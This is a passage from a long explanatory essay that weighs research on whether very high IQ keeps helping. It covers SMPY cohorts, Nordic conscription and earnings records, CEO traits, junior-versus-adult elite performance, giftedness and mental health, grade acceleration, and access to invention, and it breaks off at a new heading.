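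In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,586 people from the top 1 percent for more than 25 years and grouped them by highest degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, people with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. According to Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review, the pattern also holds after allowing for the quality of the university.

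This reply is stronger than it looks because Park and colleagues found a benefit from high scores among people with doctorates, a group in which Berkson's paradox should make that benefit look smaller. Those with lower scores probably made up for them with determination, which also helps people publish.

A person's degree and university don't show how much help they had at 13. Stanley wanted SMPY to help the children as well as study them, and Nature quotes his motto, "no more dry bones methodology". Talent searches offered able children summer courses in which those who scored 500 could finish a year of high school mathematics or chemistry in three weeks, and those who scored 700 could cover at least twice as much. The children also knew their scores. If the highest scorers got the most encouragement and the best teaching, some of their later advantage came from that.

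Agarwal and Gaule raise the same problem about the Olympiad. They acknowledge that a high score might itself improve a career, by giving a contestant confidence or a place at a better school, and that they can't test this directly.

An experiment that hid the scores from the children, their parents and their teachers for thirty years could settle the matter, but nobody has done one. It is reasonable to think that some of the advantage comes from opportunities that high scores brought. It seems unlikely that all of it does, because the patents and papers had to satisfy examiners and editors who did not know how the person had scored on a test at 12.

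### Interests and working hours

Some very able people don't want to be scientists, and others don't want to work 60 hours a week. Lubinski and Benbow agree that these preferences matter a great deal. They have claimed only that more ability is better, other things being equal, not that the score determines a person's career.

A comparison by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues shows how much interests matter. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* compared 380 people from the 1-in-10,000 group with 586 students from top graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two samples were about equally likely to hold posts at leading universities, even though the researchers had picked one by a test at 12 and the other by admission to an elite programme at about 24. But the graduate students had already chosen fields in which people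 invent things, and 26.6 percent of them had patents, compared with 14.5 percent of the 1-in-10,000 group and 19.0 percent of those in that group who had qualified in mathematics.

The pattern of a person's abilities also helps predict the work they go into. People who were better at verbal than mathematical reasoning at 13 tended to go into the humanities, and those with the opposite pattern into science and technology. In a sample of 563 people, those who later held patents had usually been stronger in spatial ability (picturing and turning shapes in the mind) than in verbal ability. SMPY gave spatial tests to only some of its members, and talent searches that rely on the SAT miss about half of the children in the top 1 percent for spatial ability.

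Differences in interests and working hours do little to support the threshold claim. If they are unrelated to test scores, they add variation but can't produce a gap between the top and bottom quarters. If high scorers in mathematics also enjoy mathematics more and work harder at it, this could explain part of the gap in scientific careers, but it explains the gap in literary publications and high incomes less convincingly.

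### Patents, tenure and genius

A critic could accept all of these results and still say that neither a patent nor tenure is a sign of genius. Many patents are for small improvements that nobody uses, and most tenured professors are soon forgotten.

Lubinski and Benbow reply that an inventor has to convince an examiner that an invention is new, and that leading universities, before granting tenure, ask outside experts whether the candidate has advanced the subject. They add that only about 1 percent of American adults hold a patent. These are fair reasons to count patents and tenure as real achievements, but not as historic ones.

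Most people in the study have done nothing historic. By about age 50, the 1,650 people whom Gelman mentions had published 85 books and 7,572 articles and received $358 million in grants. Those totals are impressive, but only 4.1 percent of the group had tenure at a major research university, and another 2.3 percent were senior executives at large or well-known companies. Lubinski and Benbow mention one participant with a Fields Medal, apparently Terence Tao, but his case is no more representative than Sidis's.

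Terman's group was too small to test for the rarest achievements, and so is SMPY's. Suppose "historic" achievement means more than 4 standard deviations above average. In the straight-line model, about one person in 2,300 in the bottom quarter of the top 1 percent reaches that level, compared with about one in 770 in the top quarter. The top quarter has three times the chance, but with 500 people in each quarter, we would expect fewer than one such person in either.

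The data on patents and publications are enough to refute the threshold claim as Gladwell put it. Someone could still argue more narrowly that extra ability helps people become successful professionals but not great geniuses. The Olympiad result counts against this for mathematics, but no comparable study exists for other fields.

### Where the numbers run out

The evidence is strongest for IQs between about 135 and 147, which are the averages of the bottom and top quarters of the whole top 1 percent. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has enough people in that range to compare members of the same generation. From there up to about 156, the evidence is weaker because it depends on comparing groups of different ages.

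At the highest levels of ability, the SAT is too easy to measure differences even among 12-year-olds. In the 1-in-10,000 group, the 21 people who later took advanced degrees in astronomy or physics had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics before they were 13. Some of them might have scored far higher if the test had included harder questions and had a higher maximum score.

Even with a harder test, researchers would have too few children to study. About one in 100 people in the top one in 10,000 is also in the top one in a million, which means an IQ of about 171 or higher. SMPY's 320 and Duke's 259 together would include about six such people. About 3.7 million babies were born in the United States each year around 1970, and about four of them would be at that level. To collect 300, researchers would have to find every one born over about 80 years.

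SMPY's web page *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists its papers on this subject under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". This seems right for a threshold at 120 or 135, but it goes too far for thresholds in general, since a threshold at 170 would produce almost the same results as no threshold.

More recent publications haven't extended the range. Lubinski's academic CV from February (Lubinski, 2026) lists no new comparison of achievement by test score from 2025 or 2026. It does list a 2025 paper on what participants think of their schooling and another in preparation on how "intellectually prodigious individuals" benefit their communities.

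## Large records of pay, leadership and early success

For decades Sweden, Finland and Norway tested most young men for military service, and all three governments keep detailed records of earnings. By linking the test results to earnings, researchers can study hundreds of thousands of men who weren't chosen for being gifted or famous. The most cited result from these records seems to support the idea of a ceiling on the benefits of intelligence.

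### Swedish wages

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the conscription test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men to their average wages around the age of 40. Over most of the wage range, better-paid men had higher scores. But above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the population mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

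The researchers found a similar but weaker flattening when they ranked men by the prestige of their jobs. According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability.

Their explanation is family background and luck. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the model of luck they draw on, which Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012. In one version, an early lucky break grows into a huge lead because success breeds success, which is known as the Matthew effect. The biggest successes then include more lucky people of moderate skill than people of the highest skill, because moderately skilled people are so much more numerous.

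### Ability at a given wage, and wages at a given ability

Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped Swedish men by wage and averaged the ability of each group. The threshold claim is about the average achievement of people at each level of ability. These two averages can follow quite different patterns, so the Swedish result doesn't show that intelligence above 115 has no effect on a man's pay.

In an invented population of 10,000 men, one in 50 of the average men, one in five of the able men and half of the very able men earn at least high pay. One in ten of these high earners then moves up to top pay by pure luck.

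| | Men | High pay | Top pay | Chance of top pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8,000 | 144 | 16 | 0.2% |
| Able | 1,800 | 324 | 36 | 2% |
| Very able | 200 | 90 | 10 | 5% |

Very able men make up 16 percent of both the men on high pay and the men on top pay, so average ability is the same in both groups. But a very able man is two and a half times as likely as an able man to reach top pay, and 25 times as likely as an average one, so greater ability helps at every level in this population.

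The Swedish plateau does count against a different claim, that the best-paid men earn twice as much as merely well-paid men because they are cleverer. The researchers were mainly arguing against this claim, because people often use it to defend very high salaries.

### The test and the professions

The Swedish and Finnish armed forces summarise test results on a nine-point scale. Terviö (2023) explains in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* that the borders between the bands are half a standard deviation apart. The top band therefore begins 1.75 standard deviations above average, at an IQ of about 126. Somebody at 126 gets the same 9 as somebody at 160, so researchers can't use these scores to find a threshold at 145.

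The scale probably didn't cause the plateau, though. In the Swedish data, the share of men with a 9 is flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of wages and falls steeply above that. Harder questions would have separated the men with 9s from one another, but they would not have put more of them in the top 1 percent of earners.

Choice of profession is a more plausible explanation for the flattening. A man who could run a bank may prefer to teach physics or treat patients. If many of the ablest men do this, they raise the average ability of the pay groups just below the top and lower it at the very top. The weaker flattening for prestige fits this explanation, since a professor ranks higher on prestige than on pay. But prestige is also a crude measure, because it is scored by occupation, so a great mathematician gets the same score as any other professor of mathematics.

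### Finland and Norway

Marko Terviö, an economist at Aalto University, circulated his reply within a month of the Swedish paper. He had scores on a very similar test and eleven years of earnings for 336,000 Finnish men, at the same ages as in the Swedish study. His graph looks much like the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners, but in the top tenth the Finnish line keeps climbing while the Swedish line flattens.

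The best-paid 1 percent of Finns had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentile points above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Twenty-nine percent of the top group scored a 9. Terviö also grouped the men by ability and found that average earnings rose with ability all the way to the top.

He then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on a larger study of more than 350,000 men from each of Finland and Norway. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces the study's abstract. The results were nearly the same in both countries, with no plateau in either. The top 1 percent of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings.

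That blog post's title overstates the result. The researchers found that ability rises most steeply among the highest earners, but a straight-line relationship would also look steeper there on a graph of percentiles. On a bell curve, the step from the 50th to the 60th percentile covers a quarter of a standard deviation, while the step from the 89th to the 99th covers 1.1. With a correlation of 0.4 and no extra effect at the top, the best-paid 1 percent would average about 1.07 standard deviations above the median earner in ability, which is close to what the researchers found.

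It is still unclear why Sweden is different, though Terviö offered some guesses. The two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich. Swedish men also took the test before military service, when some of those who later became top earners may not have been trying. In his own data, the statistical office replaces each wage in the top 1 percent with the median for that group. He notes that this flaw would tend to hide a rise in ability near the top, so it can't explain why he found one.

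The Finnish and Norwegian results are also a problem for the general explanations of the plateau. Finns benefit from luck and rich parents too, and some of the most able become professors. If these things were enough to produce a plateau in Sweden, they should have produced one in Finland and Norway. It seems safest to treat the plateau as a fact about one Swedish data set until somebody explains it.

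Bratsberg and colleagues also found that some men with high scores had very low earnings, so a brilliant clerk like Sidis, on $23 a week, would not have been an anomaly in these records. But almost none of the men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

### Swedish chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same kind of military records to study nearly all the men who ran Swedish companies. It looked at three traits measured at about age 18: cognitive ability, height, and "noncognitive ability", which covers qualities such as persistence and social skill. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on the three traits combined.

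*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2014), an earlier version, compares this with the CEOs' pay, which was in the top 0.2 percent. The traits accounted for less than a quarter of the difference between the CEOs' pay and other people's.

Regression to the mean would produce most of the gap between the top 5 percent and the top 0.2 percent, even if talent kept mattering. Someone at the top 0.2 percent mark for pay is 2.88 standard deviations above average. If pay and the combined traits correlate at 0.5 (an invented figure), we would expect that person to be 1.44 standard deviations above average on the traits, or in the top 7 to 8 percent. The real executives ranked slightly higher than that.

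Adams and colleagues found that among the chief executives, pay rose with the traits in a nearly straight line. The correlations were low, so a board could not have chosen well by test scores alone, but there was no sign that pay stopped rising above some level of the traits.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, a 2022 essay by Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, used data of this kind. They reasoned that if running companies or countries rewarded raw intelligence as chess does, their leaders should be among the most intelligent people alive. Leaders are clearly above average in intelligence but not that exceptional. So very high intelligence may bring only a modest advantage in long-term strategy, for a machine as well as for a person. Barak and Edelman presented their claims as more likely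 true than false.

Adams and colleagues compared chief executives with thousands of doctors, lawyers and engineers. The executives stood out most in noncognitive ability, so companies evidently choose them for much besides reasoning.

The argument is much weaker for very high intelligence, because it again relies on the average ability of people who hold a job to show how much ability helps. Even a million men would include only about 30 with an IQ of 160 or more, and a nine-point scale doesn't distinguish them from other high scorers. To learn how much such an IQ helps a leader, researchers would have to identify those 30, find the ones who wanted to run companies, and see how they did.

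### Four cohorts and many outcomes

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested the threshold claim in the right direction, starting from ability in youth and looking at what happened to people later. Their 48,558 participants came from four long-running studies that aimed to represent ordinary people: the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which began with the high school class of 1957, two American surveys of young people that began in 1979 and 1997, and a study of people born in Britain in 1970.

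The researchers fitted a straight line for each outcome, such as income, education, health or life satisfaction, and then checked how much better a curve predicted it. If ability stopped helping above some level, the curve should bend downwards and fit better than the line.

Higher ability was associated with better results on most outcomes. The R-square ranged from 0.002, almost zero, to 0.256, a correlation of about 0.5. Nearly all the curved relationships either barely improved the prediction or did not appear in other cohorts. Brown and colleagues concluded that there was no level at which more ability stopped helping, and almost none at which it did harm.

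Even a real threshold might make a curve fit only trivially better than a straight line. Only one person in eleven has an IQ above 120, so a threshold there would leave the other ten on the line. In the model used throughout, with a correlation of 0.5, a complete ceiling at 120 would give the curve an R-square only about 0.003 higher than the line's. The consistency between cohorts is therefore more important than the size of the improvement, since a real threshold should bend the line the same way in each cohort.

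On a bell curve, about 4,400 of the participants would have IQs above 120 and about 1,100 above 130. These large numbers, together with the comparisons within the top 1 percent, make a general threshold at 120 very hard to defend. But only about 66 participants would be above 145, and one or two above 160.

### The best juniors and the best adults

The newest evidence that people cite against prodigies concerns early success, not test scores. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) made two claims in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science* that combined 19 data sets covering 34,839 top adult performers in sport, chess, classical music, science and other fields.

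Of all the people who were among the best young performers or the best adults, nearly 90 percent were in only one of the two groups. In sport, 82 percent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72 percent of senior internationals had not competed internationally as juniors.

If 82 percent of 1,000 junior internationals drop out of the elite, 180 become senior internationals. Those 180 are 28 percent of the seniors, so there are about 643 seniors. The two groups together contain 1,000 + 643 − 180 = 1,463 people, and 180 of them, or 12 percent, belong to both. The review's unrounded figure is 13 percent. Sport for Life's *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults*, an article from a Canadian sports organisation, confuses this number with the 82 percent of juniors who drop out.

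The second claim is that the very best adults were, on average, behind their closest rivals when they were young.

| Field | The very best | Their closest rivals | Early difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 508 world-class athletes | 420 national-class athletes | The best competed at a lower level in their teens |
| Science | 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who never won | The laureates' early work ranked lower in citations |
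| Chess | 15 players who reached the world's top three | 9 who reached fourth to tenth place | The best were 62 rating points lower at age 14 |

The best adult performers also had broader experience. World-class athletes had usually practised two other sports as children and teenagers, and Nobel laureates had more experience outside their own science than winners of national prizes had. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, those that lasted tended to come from composers who had already written a lot in many genres, but less in that opera's own genre.

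None of these comparisons between the best and their rivals measured intelligence. A junior swimmer's results depend on when she started, how much she trained and how early she grew. A physicist's early citations depend on his topic and supervisor, and he earned them as an adult. Chess ratings at 14 come closer to measuring intelligence, but they also reflect years of practice, so a child can be behind because she is less able or because she started two years later. One of the chess groups also contained only nine players.

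### Base rates and overlapping groups

Early success still predicts adult success, as Güllich and colleagues note, even though the overlap between young stars and adult stars is low. In seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, the odds of reaching senior international championships were about 49 times as high for junior internationals as for everyone else. But more than 99 percent of young athletes never become junior internationals, and most senior internationals come from this far larger group.

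The percentage of "different people" also depends heavily on the sizes of the two groups. For chess, the researchers took everyone ranked in the world's top ten under the age of 14 between 2001 and 2006, and everyone in the senior top ten over a nine-year period. The junior lists contained 77 players, roughly 13 a year. The senior lists contained only 26, ten of whom were there at the start, so fewer than two newcomers joined a year. Even if every newcomer had once been a top junior, only about one junior in seven could have reached the senior lists. The two groups would still have been about 86 percent different people, only slightly below the "nearly 90 percent" in the review.

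The comparison most relevant to intelligence has the same problem. The review reports that children in the top 1 percent for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5 percent for pay are 99 percent different people. Even if all those children had become top earners, the figure would have been 80 percent, because there are five times as many people in the top 5 percent as in the top 1 percent.

The review's figure of 99 percent is what we would expect if childhood ability had no connection with pay. But it does not establish that test scores are useless for predicting high pay, because the researchers combined 2,329 gifted children from SMPY with nearly 3.9 million people from a different source, and the two datasets may not be comparable. They also measured pay in the mid-thirties, when many people with doctorates have only recently started earning.

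### Did the best really start behind?

The slower start of the best adults is harder to dismiss as a statistical artefact. Güllich and colleagues considered whether restriction of range or regression to the mean could explain it. They concluded that neither would make early and adult performance negatively correlated, as they were among the elite. They are right, because in the straight-line model, looking only at successful adults shrinks the correlation towards zero but never makes it negative.

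Other kinds of selection can make it negative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young players are early stars, and 10 of them become world-class adults and 30 become national-class. Of the other 900 players, 18 become world-class and 36 national-class. An early star is five times as likely as anyone else to become world-class. But early stars make up 36 percent of the world-class adults and 45 percent of the national-class ones, so anyone who compared only these two groups would think early success was a slight handicap.

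This could easily happen in real sport. Clubs keep coaching and paying their former junior champions, so many who would otherwise have given up would reach national level. A late developer without a reputation has to be better to get the same place.

The most pointed criticism of the review so far is a similar argument from an online discussion that colincooke started. A reader called arjie compared the result to Berkson's paradox and to Nassim Taleb's "ugly surgeon". Taleb advised patients choosing between two surgeons of equal rank to take the one who doesn't look like a surgeon, because he must have needed more skill to reach that rank despite his appearance. The reply about restriction of range doesn't answer this objection. To answer it, researchers would need to follow everyone who started in a field, including those who left, and to know who got coaching or money because of early results.

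Güllich and colleagues prefer three other explanations, which could also all be true. Children who try several fields may be more likely to find the one that suits them. Varied practice may make them better learners. Those who specialise later may run less risk of injury, exhaustion or boredom. The opposite approach can also work, as it did for the Polgár sisters, who specialised in chess from early childhood.

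In *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a statement from his university, RPTU, Güllich draws on the findings to recommend supporting young people in two or three disciplines, which need not be related. This may be good advice, but nobody assigned the athletes or laureates to a broad or narrow childhood, as Silicon Canals pointed out. Children who can try three sports may also have richer parents, better health or more natural talent, any of which could help them later.

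## Schooling, publicity and opportunity

Boris Sidis taught his son for years and promoted him to the newspapers. If the way adults treat an able child strongly affects how the child turns out, a disappointing career is weak evidence about the child's mind. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1920s, and economists have more recently studied who gets the chance to use an unusual ability.

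### Too clever for company

Leta Hollingworth became convinced, from her work with very bright children in New York, that the best level of intelligence for a happy life is well below the highest. In *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (1942), she put it at an IQ of roughly 125 to 155, which she narrowed to 130 to 150 later in the same chapter. Children in this range impress others enough to become leaders and are numerous enough to make friends with one another. She saw great difficulty only above 160.

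One boy with an IQ of 178 started school at seven and brought in his favourite books from his grandfather's library to show the other third-graders what they were missing. They threw the books on the floor and pulled his hair. Children like him could not turn to older children either, because older children treated them as babies.

Hollingworth also noticed that a child can no longer lead others once he is more than about 30 IQ points ahead of them. If the same rule held for friendship, possible friends would quickly become scarce at higher IQs, because scores follow a bell curve.

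| Child's IQ | Share of other children within 30 points | Expected number among 29 classmates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 28 |
| 130 | 50% | 14.5 |
| 145 | 16% | 4.6 |
| 160 | 2.3% | 0.7 |
| 180 | 0.04% | 0.01 |

On this account, the child lacks people to talk to and need not be odd. Schools could then solve much of the problem by putting such children together. Hollingworth's husband Harry thought the children who had joined special classes had adjusted most easily. Hollingworth expected the trouble to fade in adulthood, when people can choose their company.

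She based the range of 125 to 155 on her overall impression after many years, not on measurements of happiness at each level of IQ. For the highest scores, she relied on the 12 children in her book. Her numbers are also ratio IQs, so her upper limit of 155 is probably in the low 140s on the modern scale.

Some of her own data fit the idea badly. In 1933 she gave a personality questionnaire to 55 adolescents with childhood IQs between 135 and 190. The 36 boys scored as much less neurotic than college students. The 19 girls scored only 5 points better than the college average, a smaller gap than the 16 points that chance alone would typically produce. But the median IQ was about 153, so the results are limited evidence about children above 160.

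She also retested 21 people as young adults. The five who had scored above 180 had the best results and had won more honours and prizes than those who had scored 140 to 160. Five people are too few to prove much, but in her records the best IQ for making friends was not the best for achievement.

Later evidence supports her on friendship. Gross (2006), in *Exceptionally Gifted Children*, cites Terman's 1930 figures for the children in his group who had scored 170 or more. Terman had reports that 60 percent of the boys and 73 percent of the girls were solitary or "poor mixers". Nearly all of them had skipped grades, which had not ended their isolation, though Terman thought that most of them preferred to be alone.

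In a 1990 study described by Norman (1999), Dauber and Benbow compared children who had reached the one-in-10,000 level on the SAT before age 13 with less exceptional pupils. The higher scorers, especially those who excelled in the verbal section, considered themselves less popular and more inhibited. *Beware geeks bearing gifts*, a review of 29 studies, reports that gifted children had better well-being than others in every respect except socialisation.

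### Grady Towers and the outsiders

*The Outsiders* (Towers, 1987) based a theory of wasted genius on Hollingworth's range. Towers wrote it for the journal of the Prometheus Society, a club for people with extremely high IQs, and opened with the legend of Sidis, in which he had an IQ of 250 to 300 and foresaw black holes. The society later attached a note admitting that Sidis had kept thinking and publishing.

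Towers's most interesting evidence is a re-analysis of Terman's own data. Around 1951, when Terman's group were about 41, they took a hard verbal test, and Terman's staff rated their mental adjustment. The well-adjusted men averaged 136 points on the test, and the men with serious problems averaged 153. Towers fitted bell curves to these groups and estimated that the share of men with at least some maladjustment rose from 13 percent among the lowest scorers to 45 percent among the highest.

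Most of the 45 percent had milder troubles, such as feelings of inferiority or nervous fatigue, that didn't get in the way of their lives. On the same curves, about 14 percent of the top scorers would have had serious problems, compared with 7 percent of all the men. The correlation between test score and maladjustment works out at only about 0.19.

It is also unclear whether the unhappiness or the high test scores came first. The men took the test at about the age when Terman's staff rated them, and an unhappy, solitary man may read more and so do better on a verbal test. Childhood IQ, measured decades earlier, showed no such pattern among the men, though it may have among the few highest-scoring women.

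"It's the isolation that does the damage, not the IQ itself," Towers wrote. He thought that exceptionally gifted people from educated families usually join a profession and do well, while others take an ordinary job and pursue their real interests in private. In his account, a third group, whose ambitious parents used them to meet the parents' own needs, drop out. He put Sidis among the dropouts, but Sidis worked as a clerk and wrote a history of North America in his free time, so he seems to belong in the second group.

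He extended Hollingworth's 30 points from leadership to communication in general. For adults, he relied heavily on what he saw in high-IQ societies, whose members he called "psychological walking wounded". He also remarked that well-adjusted people rarely took part in them. If so, the societies can't show how the average person with a very high IQ is doing.

### Does very high intelligence bring mental illness?

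The best-known evidence that it does has the same weakness on a much larger scale. *High intelligence* (Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues, 2018) surveyed members of American Mensa, which requires an IQ of about 130. The researchers asked 3,715 members which conditions they had or suspected they had, and compared the answers with national averages (SENG, *Hyper Brain, Hyper Body*).

According to Big Think's *Why highly intelligent people suffer from more mental and physical disorders*, the members were 182 percent more likely than average to have a mood disorder, 83 percent more likely to have an anxiety diagnosis and 80 percent more likely to have an ADHD diagnosis. They also had far more allergies and asthma. Karpinski and colleagues suggested that a "hyper brain" goes with a "hyper body", in which the nerves and the immune system overreact.

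But people choose to join Mensa and to answer a survey about their health. Suppose that 10 percent of people have a mood disorder, whatever their IQ, and that clever people with a disorder are three and a half times as likely as other clever people to join and reply. Then 28 percent of the replies would come from people with a disorder, which reproduces the excess almost exactly even though intelligence has no effect. Nobody knows the real ratio, but loneliness could easily raise it, since lonely people have more reason to join a club.

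A better comparison takes clever and average people from the same sample. *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) used UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, to compare 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the national average with people nearer the middle. The high scorers had no more mental illness in general, and less anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They did have more allergies, so the Mensa survey's findings on physical health may be partly correct.

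Both groups of researchers used an IQ cutoff of about 130, so a difference in IQ can't easily explain why they disagree about mental illness. The disagreement probably comes from differences in how people came to be in each sample.

UK Biobank's sample is also biased. *A cross-disorder PRS-pheWAS of 5 major psychiatric disorders in UK Biobank* describes the volunteers as healthier and better educated than the British population, and 47 percent of those in its analysis had degrees. Very ill people of any IQ may have stayed away. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* avoids this problem by using records for a whole population of men. The risk of a diagnosis fell steadily as ability rose, and did not rise again among the most able. The link also held between brothers, which makes family background an unlikely explanation.

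Bipolar disorder may be an exception. The link with lower risk was weaker for it in the study of men, and *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* mentions two long-term studies in which able people had a higher risk. One of those two counted anyone with an IQ above 115 as able, so it is weak evidence about genius.

These results make it very unlikely that an IQ of 130 or more generally causes mental illness. They can't rule out an added risk at 160 or above, because if scores follow a bell curve, only about 22 of the 16,137 high scorers in UK Biobank would be in that range.

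### Children who skipped grades and children who did not

Moving a child ahead should help if isolation among slower classmates is harmful, unless being with much older classmates is worse. Gross, an Australian education researcher, followed 60 young people who had scored 160 or more on an old edition of the Stanford-Binet IQ test. Schools let 17 of them finish at least three years early, which she calls radical acceleration, and kept 33 with their own age group throughout. The other ten moved ahead by less than three years.

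By their twenties, most of those who had moved ahead two years or more at school had taken research degrees, had professional careers and were happy with their lives. Those who had moved ahead one year or not at all had generally taken less demanding courses, and many had trouble making friends. Several had not finished school or university. Six had received counselling, two of them for severe depression.

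One of the accelerated students, whom Gross calls Sally Huang, entered university at 13 and had earned a doctorate in theoretical physics by 21. Another, Chris Otway, earned a doctorate in pure mathematics at 24. Both then went into business, so a count of eminent scientists would not include them, although their lives were going very well.

Nobody randomly assigned these children to be accelerated or held back. Gross herself writes that radical acceleration suits children who are socially and emotionally mature, and mature children would probably have done better anyway. Parents also influence who is accelerated. Montour mentions a Quiz Kid whom psychologists judged ready for college at ten, but whose father kept him in his normal grade because he thought the boy would be unhappy if pushed. Luck also matters, as it did for Otway, whose headmaster happened to have visited Johns Hopkins and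 met accelerated students there. A comparison of children who differed only in that kind of luck would be much more convincing.

Another problem is how Gross recruited children for her study. She advertised for them and took referrals from psychologists, parents and teachers. A psychiatrist referred one girl with an IQ of 180 whom he was treating for severe depression after eight years with her age group. Her depression brought her into the study, where she counted as an unhappy child whom schools had held back. A contented child in an ordinary class was less likely to come to Gross's attention.

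Gross estimated that Australia had about 170 children who qualified and that she had found over 30 percent of them. But if scores of 170 are as common as Terman thought, up to 3 in 10,000, there could have been more than 500 such children. Her 60 would then be a much smaller share of the group, and perhaps less typical of it.

Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) studied a far larger sample in *Academic Acceleration in Gifted Youth and Fruitless Concerns Regarding Psychological Well-Being* and found no such contrast. They used the three SMPY groups described earlier, with 1,020, 396 and 220 participants. For each person, they recorded the age at finishing high school and the number of advanced courses and similar opportunities, then measured well-being at age 50.

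The amount of acceleration was unrelated to well-being at age 50. With 1,636 people, chance would typically move the correlation by only about 0.025, so even a weak relationship should have shown up. The researchers repeated the comparison with 478 people who had been students at leading American graduate schools in science and mathematics in 1992, and found the same result, which *Skipping grades is simple way to do* (2020) reprints. Both groups also had better well-being than the general population.

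These children weren't accelerated at random either. The lack of a relationship could hide some harm if schools mainly moved the most confident children ahead, or a benefit if parents mainly asked for acceleration when a child was miserable. *Acceleration and well-being at age 50 in the top 1%* offers some reassurance, since it reports no harm after allowing for ability, family status and motivation at 13. In *Ten-Year Longitudinal Follow-Up of Ability-Matched Accelerated and Unaccelerated Gifted Students*, Swiatek and Benbow (1991) matched pupils by sex and ability and found few differences at 23.

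The analysis by Bernstein and colleagues includes fewer than half of the 3,467 people in the original SMPY groups, and someone like Sidis would probably be missing from it. Hardly any American pupils move ahead as far as he did. The results apply best to children who move ahead a year or two or take college courses at 16.

Noreen (2025) writes that no empirical evidence supports the fear that acceleration damages well-being, and that acceleration is associated with greater success and creativity at work. The first claim seems right for ordinary acceleration, but the association with success and creativity could partly reflect which children are accelerated. Gross's results may be true of children who spend years at school with nothing to learn, but the larger study makes it hard to believe that holding bright children back usually ruins their lives.

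### Labels, parents and the press

Joan Freeman, a British psychologist, tried to separate the effects of being gifted from the effects of being called gifted. In 1974 she chose 70 children whose parents had joined a society for gifted children. *A 35-Year Comparison of Children Labelled as Gifted, Unlabelled as Gifted* describes how she matched each of them with two classmates of the same age, sex and social background. One had the same ability but no label, and the other was picked at random. She followed all the children for 35 years.

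The labelled children had significantly more emotional problems than either other group, and for some the problems lasted into their forties. When The Independent reported on the study, the participants were in their early thirties, and many of the labelled ones said their greatest regret was that their parents had called them prodigies.

The unlabelled children were just as able, so ability alone can't explain the labelled children's extra problems. The label might explain them, but parents may also join such a society because a child is already unhappy. A critic in Tes' *Gifted pupils deserve no better rest* pointed out that Freeman had admitted the society's list was highly biased towards children with emotional and social problems. He preferred his own larger sample, drawn from Mensa's membership list. The labelled children with difficulties also had more trouble at home, such as divorce,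 and Freeman cautioned against concluding that parental pressure had caused their difficulties.

Freeman's comparison is good evidence that gifted children need not be troubled, but weak evidence that labels do harm. In her own summary, she reports that the more intelligent people in her study tended to be more successful as adults, though hard work and emotional support also mattered.

No study isolates the effect of the kind of press attention Sidis had. A parent who joins a society tells a few people that a child is clever, which is far less exposure than Sidis had when a national newspaper reported his illness. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare children the press covered with equally able children whose stories editors dropped at the last minute, perhaps for bigger news. Children in the second group would be few and hard to find now.

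### Who gets the chance to invent

The evidence is much stronger on money and place. In *Who becomes an inventor in America*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors, which let them trace many of those inventors to their childhood homes. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

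Differences in early test scores accounted for relatively little of the gap, which suggests that it does not arise mainly because rich children are more able. But early school tests measure adult ability imperfectly and often have a low ceiling. If a test misses part of the difference in ability, the researchers will attribute that part to something else.

Bell and colleagues' evidence on exposure to inventors avoids much of this difficulty. Children whose families moved to a place with many inventors were more likely to invent if they had moved when young. They also tended to invent in the same technologies as the adults around them, and girls were more likely to invent in a technology where women, not just men, held patents in it. Inborn ability or generally better schooling would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern. Bell and colleagues think it more likely that children copy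 role models or benefit from their contacts.

"Who Becomes an Inventor in America? The Importance of Exposure to Innovation" concludes that the country has many "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had met inventors as children. The name is somewhat exaggerated, since a patent is usually a much smaller achievement than the theory of relativity. But women and people from poor families were as scarce among the inventors of high-impact patents as among inventors in general. If barriers had kept out only the weaker candidates from these groups, their share should have been higher among the high-impact inventors.

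### The families of Nobel laureates

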